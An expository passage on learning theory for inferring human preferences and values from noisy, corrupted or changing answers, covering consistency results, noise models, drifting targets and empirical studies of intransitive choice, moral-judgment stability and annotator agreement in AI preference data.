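Counting fails when there are infinitely many options, because most questions never come up twice. Charles Stone proved in 1977 that some simple learners still approach the lowest possible error for every pattern of choice. In one such learner, each question is described by a fixed list of numbers, such as the prices and temperatures of two holidays. The learner finds the k recorded questions most similar to the new one and predicts the majority answer. Stone showed that this works for any distribution if k keeps growing with the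 number of records but becomes a smaller and smaller share of them. A larger k averages out the variation in the answers, while a smaller share keeps the chosen questions similar to the new one.

Statisticians call this property universal consistency. It does not require preferences to be transitive, so it holds for cyclic preferences as well as rankings. No learner can identify every ranking of infinitely many options, even from perfect labels, but a universally consistent learner can approach the best possible predictions for all of them.

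Convergence in the limit puts no bound on how many comparisons the learner needs. Suppose a learner has seen 1,000 comparisons, drawn uniformly at random from a million questions whose answers were set by coin flips and then stayed fixed. It has seen at most 0.1% of the questions and can only guess the rest, so it should expect to be wrong almost half the time, while a predictor that knew the answers would never be wrong. The same construction works for any number of comparisons if the set of questions is large enough, so no fixed amount of data is enough for every distribution. Luc Devroye proved the stronger result that for any learner and any rate of improvement, however slow, there is a single distribution on which that learner improves more slowly.

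A designer can at least measure a particular predictor's error. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 740 fresh comparisons are enough to estimate it to within five percentage points with 95% confidence. But if the measured error is 30%, the designer can't tell from this test whether the person's answers are that variable or the learner could still improve.

Both the test and Stone's theorem require independent examples from a fixed distribution, so a system that learned from questions about holidays has no guarantee when someone asks it about medical care.

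### Gold's problem without a correct candidate

*Agnostic Language Identification and Generation* (Høgsgaard and Pabbaraju, 2026) applies the agnostic standard to Gold's problem of learning from positive examples. Applied to values, the learner sees a random sample of n of a person's acts and chooses from a numbered list of moral codes, each of which is a set of permitted acts. None of the codes has to be right, since the person might sometimes break her own code, or it might not be on the list. A code's error is the probability that her next act falls outside it.

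The speed of learning depends on whether some code on the list attains the floor. If one does, the expected excess error can fall almost exponentially as n grows, and in general no algorithm can do better than exponentially. For the natural method of choosing the code with the lowest observed error, the standard analysis gives only a rate of roughly 1/√n. Høgsgaard and Pabbaraju's algorithm compares the first f(n) codes on the list, where f grows slowly without limit, and picks the last one whose observed error is lower than that of every earlier code by more than 2/f(n).

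To see why this works, consider the first code on the list that attains the floor. Every code before it is worse by some fixed amount. The required margin eventually becomes smaller than that amount, so the first optimal code passes the test. A later code could replace it only by appearing better by more than the margin. Since no code is better, this would take a very misleading sample, and the probability of such a sample falls almost exponentially.

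If no code attains the floor, learning can be arbitrarily slow. For any algorithm and any rate R(n) that falls to zero, some distribution keeps the excess error at R(n)/8 or more for infinitely many n. The proof uses candidates that resemble rulebooks, each giving verdicts on finitely many cases and useless for the rest. A longer rulebook can always do better, so their errors get as close to zero as one likes without reaching it. If the correct verdicts on different cases are unrelated, the learner has to guess the ones it hasn't seen, and the distribution can be chosen so that unseen cases keep turning up for a very long time.

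The family that keeps extending its rulebook for the grandmother's verdicts could be in this position. Each edition might be more accurate than the last, but the family might be unable to predict how many more verdicts it would need to reach a given accuracy. It would do better if her verdicts on new cases resembled her earlier ones, because the proof relies on verdicts that are unrelated to each other.

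The standard also has a loophole, which Høgsgaard and Pabbaraju acknowledge by calling the standard "weak identification". It counts as an error when a code forbids something the person does, but not when a code permits something she would never do. If the list includes a code that permits everything, a learner can choose it at once and have no error.

They therefore study a stricter version, in which the learner must find a code that attains the floor and has no smaller optimal code inside it. This brings back the problem of over-generalisation, and Angluin's tell-tales become relevant again. An almost exponential rate is still possible if at least one optimal code has a tell-tale consisting only of acts the person sometimes performs. Without this condition, learning can fail even if every code on the list has a tell-tale, because the person may never perform the acts that would reveal the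 smaller code.

Generation also becomes harder when no candidate code has to be correct. If one is correct, a learner can eventually produce new acceptable acts for any countable list, even if it can't identify the code. Høgsgaard and Pabbaraju show that without this guarantee, every generator fails almost all the time on some distribution, for infinitely many sample sizes. Finding the best code doesn't help, because it may permit infinitely many acts that the person would never perform. Generation is possible again for a finite list if she sometimes performs every act that at least one of the codes permits, whatever else she does. The probability of a bad suggestion then falls exponentially, but any act she might perform counts as a good suggestion, even if it goes against her own principles.

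## Answers that are noisy, corrupted or changing

In the noisy version of the circular preference, the person's answers vary and her most common answers form a circle. Asking her repeatedly averages out the variation but does not remove the circle.

Suppose that each time someone answers a question, she gives the opposite of her usual answer with probability 0.3, independently of her other answers. If she answers the same question five times, the majority differs from her usual answer 16% of the time. This falls to 5% with 15 answers and below 2% with 25.

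A single round of the three questions about a, b and c is weak evidence of whether her usual answers follow a ranking or form a cycle. Flips produce a cycle in 21% of rounds if her usual answers follow a ranking, and she gives cyclic answers in 37% of rounds if they form a cycle. After 25 repetitions of each question, the majority answers match her usual answers on all three questions about 95% of the time in both cases. In the running example, where the flip rate is one third, about 100 repetitions of each question are enough for 99%, and more repetition only makes the cycle clearer.

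A person's answers can form a cycle over many rounds even if no single round shows one. Suppose she picks one of her three criteria at the start of each round and uses it for all three questions. Each round then gives a consistent ranking, but over many rounds she chooses a over b, b over c, and c over a, each two thirds of the time.

Repetition helps only if the answers are independent. Someone who remembers what she said a minute ago may repeat a slip to appear consistent.

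### Flips at a fixed rate

Angluin and Laird (1988), in *Learning From Noisy Examples*, studied the mildest kind of noise, in which the questions are unaffected and each answer is flipped independently with the same probability η, below one half. They proved that for any finite class of hypotheses containing the target, it is enough to choose the hypothesis that disagrees with the fewest answers.

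Flips make good and bad hypotheses harder to tell apart. At a flip rate of η, a hypothesis that is wrong on a share d of the questions disagrees with a share η + d(1 − 2η) of the answers. If η is 30%, the correct ranking disagrees with 30% of the answers, and a ranking that is wrong on 5% of the questions disagrees with 32%, so the learner has to detect a gap of two percentage points instead of five. For ten options, replacing ε with 0.02 in the agnostic bound gives about 94,000 comparisons, against 360 without noise. Laird had already found a better bound in 1987, which grows in proportion to 1/ε instead of 1/ε².

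The learner can estimate the flip rate without knowing it in advance, using the lowest disagreement rate of any hypothesis in the class. But this works only if the person's usual answers fit some hypothesis. In the noisy running example, the best ranking disagrees with 44% of the answers. A learner that assumed a ranking with random flips would estimate her flip rate at 44%, when it is one third and the cycle accounts for the rest. The learner could detect this mistake by repeating individual questions.

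Finding the hypothesis with the fewest disagreements can take too long. Angluin and Laird proved that the task is NP-hard even for simple rules that require certain features to be present. They also found a method that avoids this search and works for a larger class, including rules made of conditions on ten features each. The learner tests each condition by looking at the acts that break it. If the condition belongs to the person's rule, all these acts are really unacceptable, so she labels them "acceptable" only when she flips the label, a share η of the time. If the condition doesn't belong, and many of the acts that break it are acceptable under her rule, she labels a noticeably larger share "acceptable". The learner drops those conditions and can ignore any that acts hardly ever break. This takes polynomial time, although there is evidence that no efficient learner exists for the ten-feature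 class in the agnostic setting.

Rankings are also easy to learn under this kind of noise. If the learner compares every pair equally often, better options win more comparisons on average, so sorting by wins eventually gives the right order.

### Flip rates that vary

A fixed flip rate is unrealistic because people presumably slip more often on hard questions than on easy ones. Massart noise allows the rate to differ between questions as long as it stays below some limit under one half. The person's unflipped answer is then still the more common one on every question, so the bound for a fixed rate still holds if η is the highest flip rate.

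Computation becomes harder when the error rate varies between questions, because shortcuts that assume a fixed rate no longer work. Suppose a person ranks a first, b second and c third. She flips 40% of her answers when a is one of the options, but only 5% when she compares b with c. If she compares each pair once, a wins 1.2 times on average and b wins 1.35 times, so sorting by wins puts b first. For rankings, a learner can still use approximation methods that work for any pattern of answers.

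Other classes are harder to learn when the flip rate varies between questions. One such class is rules that add up weighted features and accept an act if the total is high enough. Efficient methods can learn these rules fully when the flip rate is fixed. For Massart noise, Ilias Diakonikolas, Themis Gouleakis and Christos Tzamos found an efficient method in 2019, but it guarantees only that the share of answers it gets wrong is not much above the highest flip rate. If a person flips 30% of her answers to a few hard questions and 1% of the rest, the guarantee is still about 30%. Later work gave evidence that a broad family of efficient methods cannot do much better. There is also evidence that efficient methods cannot give even this weak a guarantee in the agnostic setting.

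If the flip rate exceeds one half on some questions, the best-fitting hypothesis can be wrong even with unlimited data. In an example from Angluin and Laird, the target contains two items. We can think of them as acts that a person finds acceptable, one of which embarrasses her. Questions about the embarrassing act make up 10% of the total, and she calls it unacceptable 60% of the time. She mislabels the other act 48% of the time. Her real standard disagrees with 49.2% of her answers, while a rule that forbids the embarrassing act disagrees with 47.2%. Repeating the questions would strengthen the evidence for the wrong rule. A learner that sees only her answers cannot tell whether she means what she usually says.

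### Close calls

People may also waver more as two options get closer in value. This happens in many models of choice, including the Bradley-Terry model, in which the chance of preferring one option to another depends only on the difference between their scores. As that difference shrinks, the flip rate approaches one half, so no bound below one half holds for every pair of options.

Close calls take many more repetitions to settle. If a person picks the better option 70% of the time, the majority of 15 answers is right with 95% probability. If she picks it 51% of the time, the learner needs about 6,800 answers for the same confidence. A mistake may not matter much if she wavers because the options are almost equally good. But she could also waver between two careers because they are hard to compare, and then a mistake might be serious.

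When close calls are rare, the amount of data a learner needs lies between the realizable and agnostic bounds. Sorting options by wins also works again in the Bradley-Terry model, because an option with a higher score is more likely to beat any given rival than an option with a lower score is.

### Malicious errors

In 1985 Valiant proposed a much harsher model. With probability β, an adversary replaces an example with anything it likes, including a question that would never normally come up. The adversary knows the target and the learner's current state. In *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors* (1993), Kearns and Li proved that for almost any class, no learner can guarantee an error below ε unless β is less than ε/(1 + ε).

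Their proof constructs two situations that look the same to the learner. Suppose two moral codes agree on most acts, but code 1 permits u and forbids w, while code 2 permits w and forbids u. The learner can ask for examples of acceptable acts:

1. If code 1 is right, a share ε of the genuine examples are u and the rest are acts that both codes permit. The adversary always inserts w. The learner sees u with probability (1 − β)ε and w with probability β.
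2. If code 2 is right, a share ε of the genuine examples are w, and the adversary always inserts u. The learner sees w with probability (1 − β)ε and u with probability β.

When β = ε/(1 + ε), these probabilities are all equal, so the two streams are identical. The adversary can do the same with examples of unacceptable acts. The learner then has to guess, and the wrong code has an error of ε.

A learner that aims for 90% accuracy can tolerate malicious errors in at most about 9% of its examples. If 30% of the examples are malicious, no learner can guarantee an error below 43%, whereas if 30% of the labels are flipped at random, enough data can bring the error arbitrarily close to zero. Kearns and Li showed that a hypothesis with close to the fewest disagreements with the examples is accurate enough if the malicious error rate is below a quarter of the target error rate and the sample is large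 enough.

Learners that see only acceptable acts tolerate less corruption. For rules made of conditions on n features, the tolerable rate of malicious examples is below ε/(n − 1), where ε is the target error. With ten features and a target error of 5%, that limit is about one example in 180. Even random mislabelling defeats these learners at rates near ε, because they have no examples of unacceptable acts to compare with.

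Efficient learning is harder still. Kearns and Li considered a learner that must answer with one of these same rules. They showed that getting close to the best tolerable rate in polynomial time is at least as hard as improving on the best approximation then known for set cover, the problem of covering a collection of items with as few of the available sets as possible.

Most people who answer questions about their values aren't trying to mislead anyone, so this model is usually too pessimistic. It fits organised groups that submit false ratings. It is also useful when errors follow a pattern that nobody has identified, since its guarantees hold for errors of any kind.

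### False examples in an endless stream

In Gold's model, a learner given positive examples could trust that all of them belonged to the target. The section *Inaccurate Data* in the textbook *Systems That Learn* (1999) distinguishes noisy texts, which include items from outside the target, from incomplete texts, which leave out some of its members, and calls texts that do both imperfect.

One false item can be enough to prevent identification. If each person has exactly one taboo, a learner can easily tell people apart when given correct texts. But if each person's text may include her taboo act by mistake, they can all produce the same text, containing every possible act, and the learner cannot tell them apart.

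Stephan (1996), in *Noisy Inference and Oracles*, gave the learner more help by assuming that every correct item appears infinitely often and that false items appear only finitely many times in total. He proved that there is still no learner that can identify both of two sets if one is a proper subset of the other.

Suppose a learner must tell whether a person is a vegan or a vegetarian who eats eggs and cheese. With a correct text, it would guess "vegan" until it saw her eat eggs or cheese. With a noisy text, a learner that succeeds on vegetarians must reach some record after which no further vegetarian dishes change its guess of "vegetarian". Otherwise, someone could arrange the dishes to make it change its guess forever. If only vegan dishes follow that record, each repeated infinitely often, the result is a valid noisy text for a vegan, because only finitely many dishes are false. But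 the learner keeps guessing "vegetarian", since vegan dishes are also vegetarian.

Comparisons are much more robust. Stephan showed that if each question has exactly one correct answer, false answers of this kind do not make any class harder to identify. The learner can look for the earliest point after which the answers no longer contradict each other, and ignore everything before it. It eventually discards every false answer, because each one contradicts a correct answer that keeps recurring. A person who is never indifferent gives exactly one correct answer to each comparison, so the result applies to her even if her preferences are cyclic.

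The learner needs a different method if false examples never stop. Wu and Heinz (2023), in *String Extension Learning Despite Noisy Intrusions*, studied sets defined by which features their members may have. Their learner is given the noise rate and accepts a feature only if it appears in a larger share of the examples than that rate. This works if every permitted feature is common enough and every forbidden one stays below the noise rate. A learner of values given a 5% noise rate would reject any genuine feature of a person's conduct that appeared in only 1% of her acts, such as her willingness to break a promise in an emergency.

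### Generation from a corrupted stream

Generation, where the learner only has to keep naming new members of the target, is possible with far more corruption. Raman and Raman (2025), in *Generation from Noisy Examples*, proved that generation is still possible for every countable class if the stream contains finitely many false examples, even if the learner doesn't know how many. However, they constructed a countable class for which a fixed number of examples is enough without noise, but no fixed number is enough if even one example can be false.

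*Language Generation with Infinite Contamination* (Mehrotra, Velegkas and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple way to handle finitely many errors. The learner adds to its list of candidates every set that can be made from a candidate by adding or removing finitely many items. The list is still countable and now contains the set of items that appear in the stream, so Kleinberg and Mullainathan's algorithm works on the longer list. The learner may name a few false items at first, but there are only finitely many, and each stops counting as new once it appears in the stream.

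This doesn't work for infinitely many errors, because the longer list would no longer be countable. Mehrotra and colleagues proved that generation is still possible for all countable classes if the share of false examples approaches zero, even if the stream also omits infinitely many members of the target. Their learner gives each candidate a priority and lowers it whenever too many of the examples so far fall outside that candidate. The target's priority eventually stops falling, while unsuitable candidates keep moving down. The learner then takes as many of the top candidates as it can while they still share infinitely many items, and names a shared item that has not appeared.

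If the share of false examples doesn't approach zero, the learner can't succeed on some finite classes of codes. When the stream alternates between the acts permitted by two codes that share no permitted acts, half of the examples are false whichever code is right, and the learner can't know which code to follow. The learner can sometimes succeed at lower rates. With three candidate codes and at most 30% false examples under each, at least 10% of the examples fit all three, so the learner can look for new acts that all three permit.

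Covering a good share of the target is harder. Finitely many errors do not reduce the coverage a learner can guarantee, but for some classes, infinitely many errors can reduce it to zero, however rare they become. Mehrotra and colleagues recovered a guarantee by restricting the order of the stream. If the nth example, when it is genuine, is always among the first Mn members of the target, a learner can cover almost 1/(2M) of the target, as long as the share of errors approaches zero. Streams that show simple cases before difficult ones would meet this ordering condition.

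*Language Generation in the Limit: Noise, Loss, and Feedback* (Bai, Panigrahi and Zhang, 2025) constructs, for every number i, an uncountable class for which generation is possible with i false examples but impossible with i + 1. Another uncountable class in the paper allows generation with any finite number of errors only if the learner knows an upper bound on that number. The paper also shows that a learner that can keep asking whether particular items belong to the target can identify any target in a countable class, assuming every answer is correct.

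None of these results limits how many mistakes the learner makes before it succeeds. *Mistake-Bounded Language Generation* (2026) gives such a limit for a finite class of candidates. With N candidates and M false examples, a learner makes at most 2(M + log₂ N) mistakes. For 1,000 moral codes and 20 false examples, that is at most 59 bad suggestions.

### Targets that drift

So far the target has been fixed and only the evidence about it has been faulty. *Tracking Drifting Concepts By Minimizing Disagreements* (Helmbold and Long, 1994) studies a target that keeps changing. It compares the learner to Rip van Winkle, who wakes from time to time in a changed world. Each time he wakes, he has to judge whether an action suits the current state of the world, and he learns the right answer just before he falls asleep again.

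In their model, successive targets may disagree on a random question with probability at most Δ. The learner chooses the hypothesis that disagrees with the fewest of its most recent examples and ignores the rest. For a class of VC dimension d, it can keep the probability of a mistake below ε as long as Δ is at most a constant times

ε²/(d ln(1/ε)).

For some common classes, Helmbold and Long proved that no learner can tolerate drift faster than a constant times ε²/d, so their method is close to the best possible.

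A record of m examples leaves an error of roughly d/m from limited data and roughly mΔ from outdated examples. The total is smallest when the two are equal, at m = √(d/Δ), which gives an error of about √(dΔ), ignoring constants and logarithms. Rankings of ten options have a VC dimension of d = 9. If each change affects one answer in 10,000 (Δ = 0.0001), the learner should use about 300 recent comparisons, and its error will be around 3%. If each change affects one answer in 100, it should use about 30, and its error will be around 30%.

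No method can converge on the right answer if the target never stops changing, because any hypothesis the learner settled on would become wrong after a later change. The learner also cannot be sure of the current target, since the latest change may affect a question that has not come up since. The best it can do is keep its error low, though the error can approach zero if the changes become small enough over time.

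Hanneke, Kanade and Yang (2015), in *Learning with a Drifting Target Concept*, removed the need to know the speed of drift in advance. Their learner looks back over the longest recent period in which some hypothesis makes few mistakes. This period grows while tastes are stable and shrinks when they change. The guarantee assumes each answer is correct for the target at that moment. If answers are noisy, the learner also has to decide whether a surprising answer is a mistake or the start of a change.

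Suppose the shopper who preferred mustard A to mustard C comes to prefer C, and 30% of her answers misstate her preference, both before and after the change. A learner that follows the majority of her last 25 answers is wrong less than 2% of the time while her taste is stable, but it typically needs about 13 new answers to detect the change. With only her last five answers, it typically needs about three new ones, but it is wrong 16% of the time while her taste is stable.

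### Regret

Regret measures a learner's performance without assuming that the answers come from a particular target or distribution. It is the number of mistakes the learner makes over T questions, minus the number made by the best fixed hypothesis in its class, chosen with hindsight. If regret grows more slowly than T, the learner's average performance eventually matches or beats that of the best fixed hypothesis.

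A randomised version of weighted majority achieves this. It follows each hypothesis with a probability proportional to its weight and lowers the weights of those that make mistakes. With N hypotheses and T questions, its expected regret is at most √(T ln(N)/2), as long as the answers do not depend on its random choices. If the hypotheses are all the rankings of ten options, the bound for 10,000 questions is about 275 extra mistakes, or fewer than three per 100 questions.

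Low regret means little if every fixed hypothesis does badly. When half of the questions about A and C come before the shopper's change of taste and half after it, any fixed ranking gets one of those halves wrong, except where she flips her answer. It is better to compare the learner with the best sequence of rankings that changes at most k times. Treating each such sequence as a hypothesis gives a bound of about 660 extra mistakes for three changes over the same 10,000 questions. This bound is higher because there are many more sequences than rankings, but to meet it the learner has to adapt when her taste changes.

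A learner cannot list all these sequences in practice. Helmbold and Long describe a simpler method by Nick Littlestone and Manfred Warmuth, which keeps every weight above a minimum. The weight of a ranking that has been wrong for years can then recover quickly if the person comes to agree with that ranking. If the target changes k times, the upper bound on mistakes grows by about a factor of k.

Both the tracking bounds and these regret bounds assume that the changes don't depend on what the learner does, which may be false for a system that recommends products or gives advice.

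Drift can also look like a cycle. Suppose someone ranks three holidays a, b, c in one year, b, c, a in the next, and c, a, b in the third, and answers each question the same number of times every year. Over the three years, she chooses a over b, b over c, and c over a two thirds of the time each, like the person who consults three criteria at random. A learner that kept only the totals could not tell the two people apart, but if it also kept the dates, it would find a different ranking for each year.

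## How inconsistent human choices are

Only experiments can measure the error floor for rankings on real people's choices. The results are hard to interpret because slips, changes of mind and truly cyclic preferences can all produce the same answers.

### Tversky's gambles

Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, tried to produce cycles in people's choices. He used five gambles, a to e, starting with a 7/24 chance of winning $5.00 for a. Each later gamble had a slightly higher chance and a slightly smaller prize, ending with an 11/24 chance of $4.00 for e. The cards showed the prize as a number but the chance only as the black part of a disc, so neighbouring gambles looked about equally likely to pay. Tversky expected some people to choose between neighbours by the prize, taking a over b, b over c, c over d, and d over e. The difference in chances between a and e is easy to see,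 so the same people might choose e over a, completing the cycle.

He screened 18 Harvard students and kept the eight who leaned towards this pattern. Over five weekly sessions, they answered each of the ten pairs 20 times. Six of the eight broke weak stochastic transitivity, which requires that if someone chooses x over y at least half the time, and y over z at least half the time, they also choose x over z at least half the time. Ignoring exact ties, this condition holds when some ranking can predict a person's choices as well as any other rule.

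The first participant chose a over b 75% of the time, b over c 85%, c over d 80%, and d over e 85%, but also chose e over a 85% of the time. The ranking that best fits this person's 200 answers disagrees with 38% of them, while predicting the more common answer to each question would be wrong on 28%. The 10-point difference comes from requiring the predictions to follow a ranking. In the noisy running example, the difference is 11 points.

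Another participant said he took the higher payoff when the gambles were close and the better chance of winning when they were far apart. When asked whether this could lead to intransitive choices, he replied, "I do not think so, but I am not sure."

Since Tversky selected both the people and the gambles, his experiment shows that cycles can occur but not how common they are. In a shorter test on 36 unscreened students, 13 showed cycles. Only six did when he made the differences in the chances of winning larger.

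### Cycles or changing rankings?

In *Transitivity of Preferences*, Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011) argue that a person can produce Tversky's pattern while having a consistent ranking at every moment, like the person who consults one of three criteria at random. In their example, a student offers his adviser two places for each meeting. She teaches in a different building on each of three days and always picks the nearer place. Her choices form the same circle, and she makes each choice in it two thirds of the time.

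This explanation can be tested. If a person always has some ranking, her preferences are transitive at every moment. Writing P(x, y) for the probability that she chooses x over y, it follows that

P(x, y) + P(y, z) − P(x, z) ≤ 1.

For the adviser, the left side is 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1, exactly the limit. If she chose each option in the circle 70% of the time, the left side would be 1.1, and no mixture of rankings could explain her choices. With up to five options, a mixture of rankings can produce a set of choice probabilities if and only if every triple satisfies this inequality.

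Six of Tversky's eight participants gave answers outside these limits, but the violation was statistically significant for only one of them. Regenwetter and colleagues repeated the experiment with 18 unscreened students and three sets of gambles, again asking about each pair 20 times. Two of the 54 data sets broke the limits significantly, which is about what chance would produce at the 5% level, and both came from the same student. They also reanalysed 107 data sets that pooled answers from many people and found four significant violations. In simulations, their test detected 77% of randomly chosen patterns that no mixture of rankings could produce, so it would probably have detected large violations if they were common.

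They also warn against measuring inconsistency by counting cycles. Suppose someone's pairwise choices among 102 options match a ranking except for one reversed pair. The reversal creates one cyclic triple if a single option lies between the two in the ranking, but 100 if the two are at opposite ends. In both cases, the best-fitting ranking disagrees with the person's choices on only one pair.

A good fit to a mixture of rankings does not prove that a person has rankings. Someone whose preferences ran in a circle on half of all days and in the reverse circle on the other half would never have a ranking. Yet she would choose each option in a pair half the time, which is well within the limits for a mixture of rankings. *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference* (Birnbaum, 2011) compares this method with one that assumes a person keeps the same preferences throughout a block of questions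 but sometimes makes errors. If researchers ask each question twice in a block, they can estimate how often the person errs and test whether her underlying preferences contain cycles. The students in these experiments had to choose one gamble from each pair, so the data cannot show whether they were indifferent.

Other researchers still find evidence of cycles. Ranyard and Taylor, in *Intransitivity and transitivity of preferences*, reviewed six replications of Tversky's task and found that many individuals broke weak stochastic transitivity in predictable ways. Butler and Pogrebna (2018), in *Predictably intransitive preferences*, designed lotteries around a paradox of probability. For example, suppose three lotteries each pay one of three prizes with equal probability:

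- The first pays $2, $4 or $9.
- The second pays $1, $6 or $8.
- The third pays $3, $5 or $7.

If the draws are independent, the first lottery has a 5/9 chance of paying more than the second, the second has the same chance against the third, and so does the third against the first. Someone who always picks the lottery more likely to pay more will therefore choose in a cycle. Butler and Pogrebna found that cycles could be the most common pattern on their lotteries, even after allowing for random variation among rankings. They also found context effects, in which people's choices between options depended on which others were available.

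The dispute is mainly about what goes on in a person's mind when she chooses. It matters less for the error floor, because a learner that returns one fixed ranking does equally badly whether her preferences are cyclic or she keeps switching between rankings. But if her ranking depends on something the learner can observe, such as which building she is in, the learner can avoid this error by using a different ranking for each case.

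### An index based on wasted money

Economists often test consistency with budgets instead of pairs. Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2013), in *Who Is (More) Rational?*, ran an online experiment with 1,182 adults from a panel designed to represent the Dutch-speaking population of the Netherlands. In each of 25 rounds, participants divided points between a blue and a red account, and the exchange rate between the accounts changed each round. Participants were paid real money for one randomly chosen round, based on the points in one of its two accounts, also chosen at random.

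Suppose that in one round a person can have up to 100 blue points, up to 50 red points, or any mixture on the straight line between the two. She chooses 20 blue and 40 red. In another round, the limits are 50 blue and 100 red, and she chooses 40 blue and 20 red. Her second choice would have used only 80% of what the first round allowed, since 40/100 + 20/50 = 0.8, so she seems to prefer her first choice. But her first choice would also have used only 80% of what the second round allowed, so she seems to prefer her second.

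The generalized axiom of revealed preference rules out such contradictions, including longer cycles of choices. If a person's choices satisfy it, some utility function fits them all. The test assumes that people want more points, because someone indifferent between all allocations could choose anything without contradicting herself.

Choi and colleagues measure violations with the critical cost efficiency index, proposed by Sydney Afriat. The index is the largest fraction by which every budget can be multiplied to remove all contradictions. In the example it is 0.8, because each choice cost 80% of the other budget. A score of 1 means the choices are fully consistent, and 0.8 means, roughly, that the person wasted up to 20% of her budget.

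The average score was 0.88, compared with 0.66 for simulated people who chose at random. About 23% of participants had no violations, and 45% scored above 0.95. Participants under 35 averaged 0.92, and those aged 65 or over averaged 0.84. Choi and colleagues also found that a one-standard-deviation increase in consistency was associated with 15–19% more household wealth, even after accounting for income and education.

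Choi and colleagues suggest that people may have been inconsistent because they made slips, used simple rules to cope with hard problems, or had preferences that shifted with some unobserved factor. The experiment cannot separate these causes because it drew budgets at random instead of repeating them. Consistent choices can also mislead, because a person may satisfy the axiom by following a simple rule that does not reflect what she really prefers.

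### The fewest choices to discard

The efficiency index measures the size of the violations, so a single large one can give someone a low score. The Houtman-Maks index instead counts the fewest choices one has to discard before a rational preference fits the rest. Some researchers, including Choi and colleagues, report the number of choices kept.

Divided by the total number of observations, the number discarded is the error floor of agnostic learning, measured on the sample:

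1. Suppose the best-fitting rational preference disagrees with k of a person's n choices. Discarding those k choices leaves a set that it fits, so the index is at most k.
2. Suppose discarding j choices leaves a consistent set. Some rational preference fits all the remaining choices, so it disagrees with at most j of the original ones. Since the best-fitting preference disagrees with k, j cannot be smaller than k.

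The index is therefore exactly k, and k/n is the lowest error rate any rational preference can have on these choices. For pairwise choices without ties, computing the index is again the minimum feedback arc set problem. For Tversky's first participant, the index is 76 of 200 answers, or 38%.

In the Dutch experiment by Choi and colleagues, the best-fitting utility function for each participant matched an average of 22.4 of the 25 choices, so the average error floor was about 11%. It matched at least 23 choices for half of the participants, but no more than 19 for about one in ten, whose floor was therefore at least 24%. These figures probably understate the error on new choices, because with only 25 observations and so many possible utility functions, the best one will fit some choices by luck.

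The Houtman-Maks index treats all mistakes alike. In 2015 the economists Jose Apesteguia and Miguel Ballester proposed the swaps index, which also reflects how bad each choice is. For a given ranking, it counts the available options that rank above the chosen one and adds up these counts over all observations. The index is the smallest total across all possible rankings. Choosing the least favourite of five holidays adds four swaps, while choosing the second favourite adds only one. The Houtman-Maks index would count each as one error. With pairwise choices, the two indices are the same because only one option can rank above the chosen one.

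### Asking the same moral question again

Choices between gambles are poor evidence about moral values, since people might be more consistent about those. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024), Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues asked people which of two patients should receive the only available kidney. The patients differed in features such as years of life gained and number of dependents. Participants answered 60 questions per session in up to ten sessions over two weeks, and six questions appeared in every session. The analysis covered 19 people in the first study and 52 in the second.

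On questions where nearly everyone agreed, people almost never changed their answers. On the three controversial questions in the second study, they went against their most common answer 12–14% of the time. Only five of the 52 participants answered all six repeated questions the same way every time. Carelessness does not seem to be the main cause, because people took longer over the answers that went against their usual choice. They also changed their answers more often when a model of their other choices gave the two patients similar scores, which is consistent with people being less consistent on close calls.

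Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2026), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, repeated the design with more people and tried to separate change from noise. They analysed 404 people who had completed at least three sessions. On average, participants departed from their most common answer 6–20% of the time, depending on the question. The researchers also fitted a separate model for each person in each session, which predicted the person's choices from the patients' features. The further apart two sessions were, the less their models agreed, although the correlation was weak (−0.12). Random slips alone would not produce this trend, so some people's standards probably drifted.

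Some participants came to rely more heavily on the one feature they considered most important. They might have been tired or have worked out what they really thought, but their choices alone can't show which. Others kept changing the weight they gave to different features. For the 153 people who were least stable on both measures, neural networks trained on their own choices had an error rate about 16 percentage points higher than for the 147 most stable people.

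Other kinds of moral judgment seem no more stable. Boerstler and colleagues cite a study in which 8–20% of participants switched sides when asked again about sacrificial dilemmas, such as whether to kill one person to save several. Rehren, in *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time*, found that judgments about such dilemmas were about as stable as answers to two moral questionnaires.

A person can repeat every answer perfectly and still have cyclic preferences, so none of these studies tests for cycles. Each also covers a few weeks at most, which is too short to show how values change over a lifetime.

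### Agreement between annotators

Developers train AI systems on comparisons made by people called annotators. To measure an annotator's consistency, researchers have to give her the same comparison twice. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) recommends this as a quality check because researchers then compare each annotator only with herself, so differences of opinion between annotators do not affect the result.

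Few datasets check whether people make the same choice twice. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated a total of 75 comparisons of AI responses after three days. They preferred the same response both times in 68% of cases. The figure was 74% when they had first called one response much better, and 59% when they had called it slightly better. Participants could also answer "about the same", so some changes may have been to or from a tie rather than to the other response. With only 75 comparisons, the overall figure could be off by about 11 percentage points in either direction.

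An agreement rate is not itself a limit on how well a learner can predict. If two independent answers to the same question agree at an average rate A, the accuracy of the best possible predictor lies between

A and (1 + √(2A − 1))/2.

At 68% agreement, the best predictor would be right between 68% and 80% of the time, so at least a fifth of its predictions would be wrong. Its accuracy would be 80% if every question had the same flip rate, and 68% if people always gave the same answer to some questions and answered the rest by coin flip.

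Most studies measure agreement between different annotators. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) covers 5,651 comparisons of research reports, each labelled by three experts from a pool of 16. Pairs of experts agreed 71% of the time. Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.43 overall, ranging from 0.35 for the arts to 0.50 for law. By the formula above, a predictor that knew the most common answer to each question would match a new expert's label between 71% and 83% of the time. The 71% figure is therefore closer to a lower limit, although the paper treats it as a practical upper limit for any model trained on the labels.

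Some datasets look more consistent partly because of how researchers built them. *Omni-Reward* (2025) reports a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.70 (a measure similar to kappa), but the researchers had removed 15% of the samples because the annotators could not agree. *Reward Lightning* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.68 for video comparisons, after repeated calibration between annotators. These procedures may reduce careless errors, but they can also remove real disagreements about values.

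In *TaP* (2025), human annotators agreed with each other almost 80% of the time, while AI annotators agreed with each other more than 90% of the time. A dataset labeled by AI would therefore look more consistent than the people it is supposed to represent.

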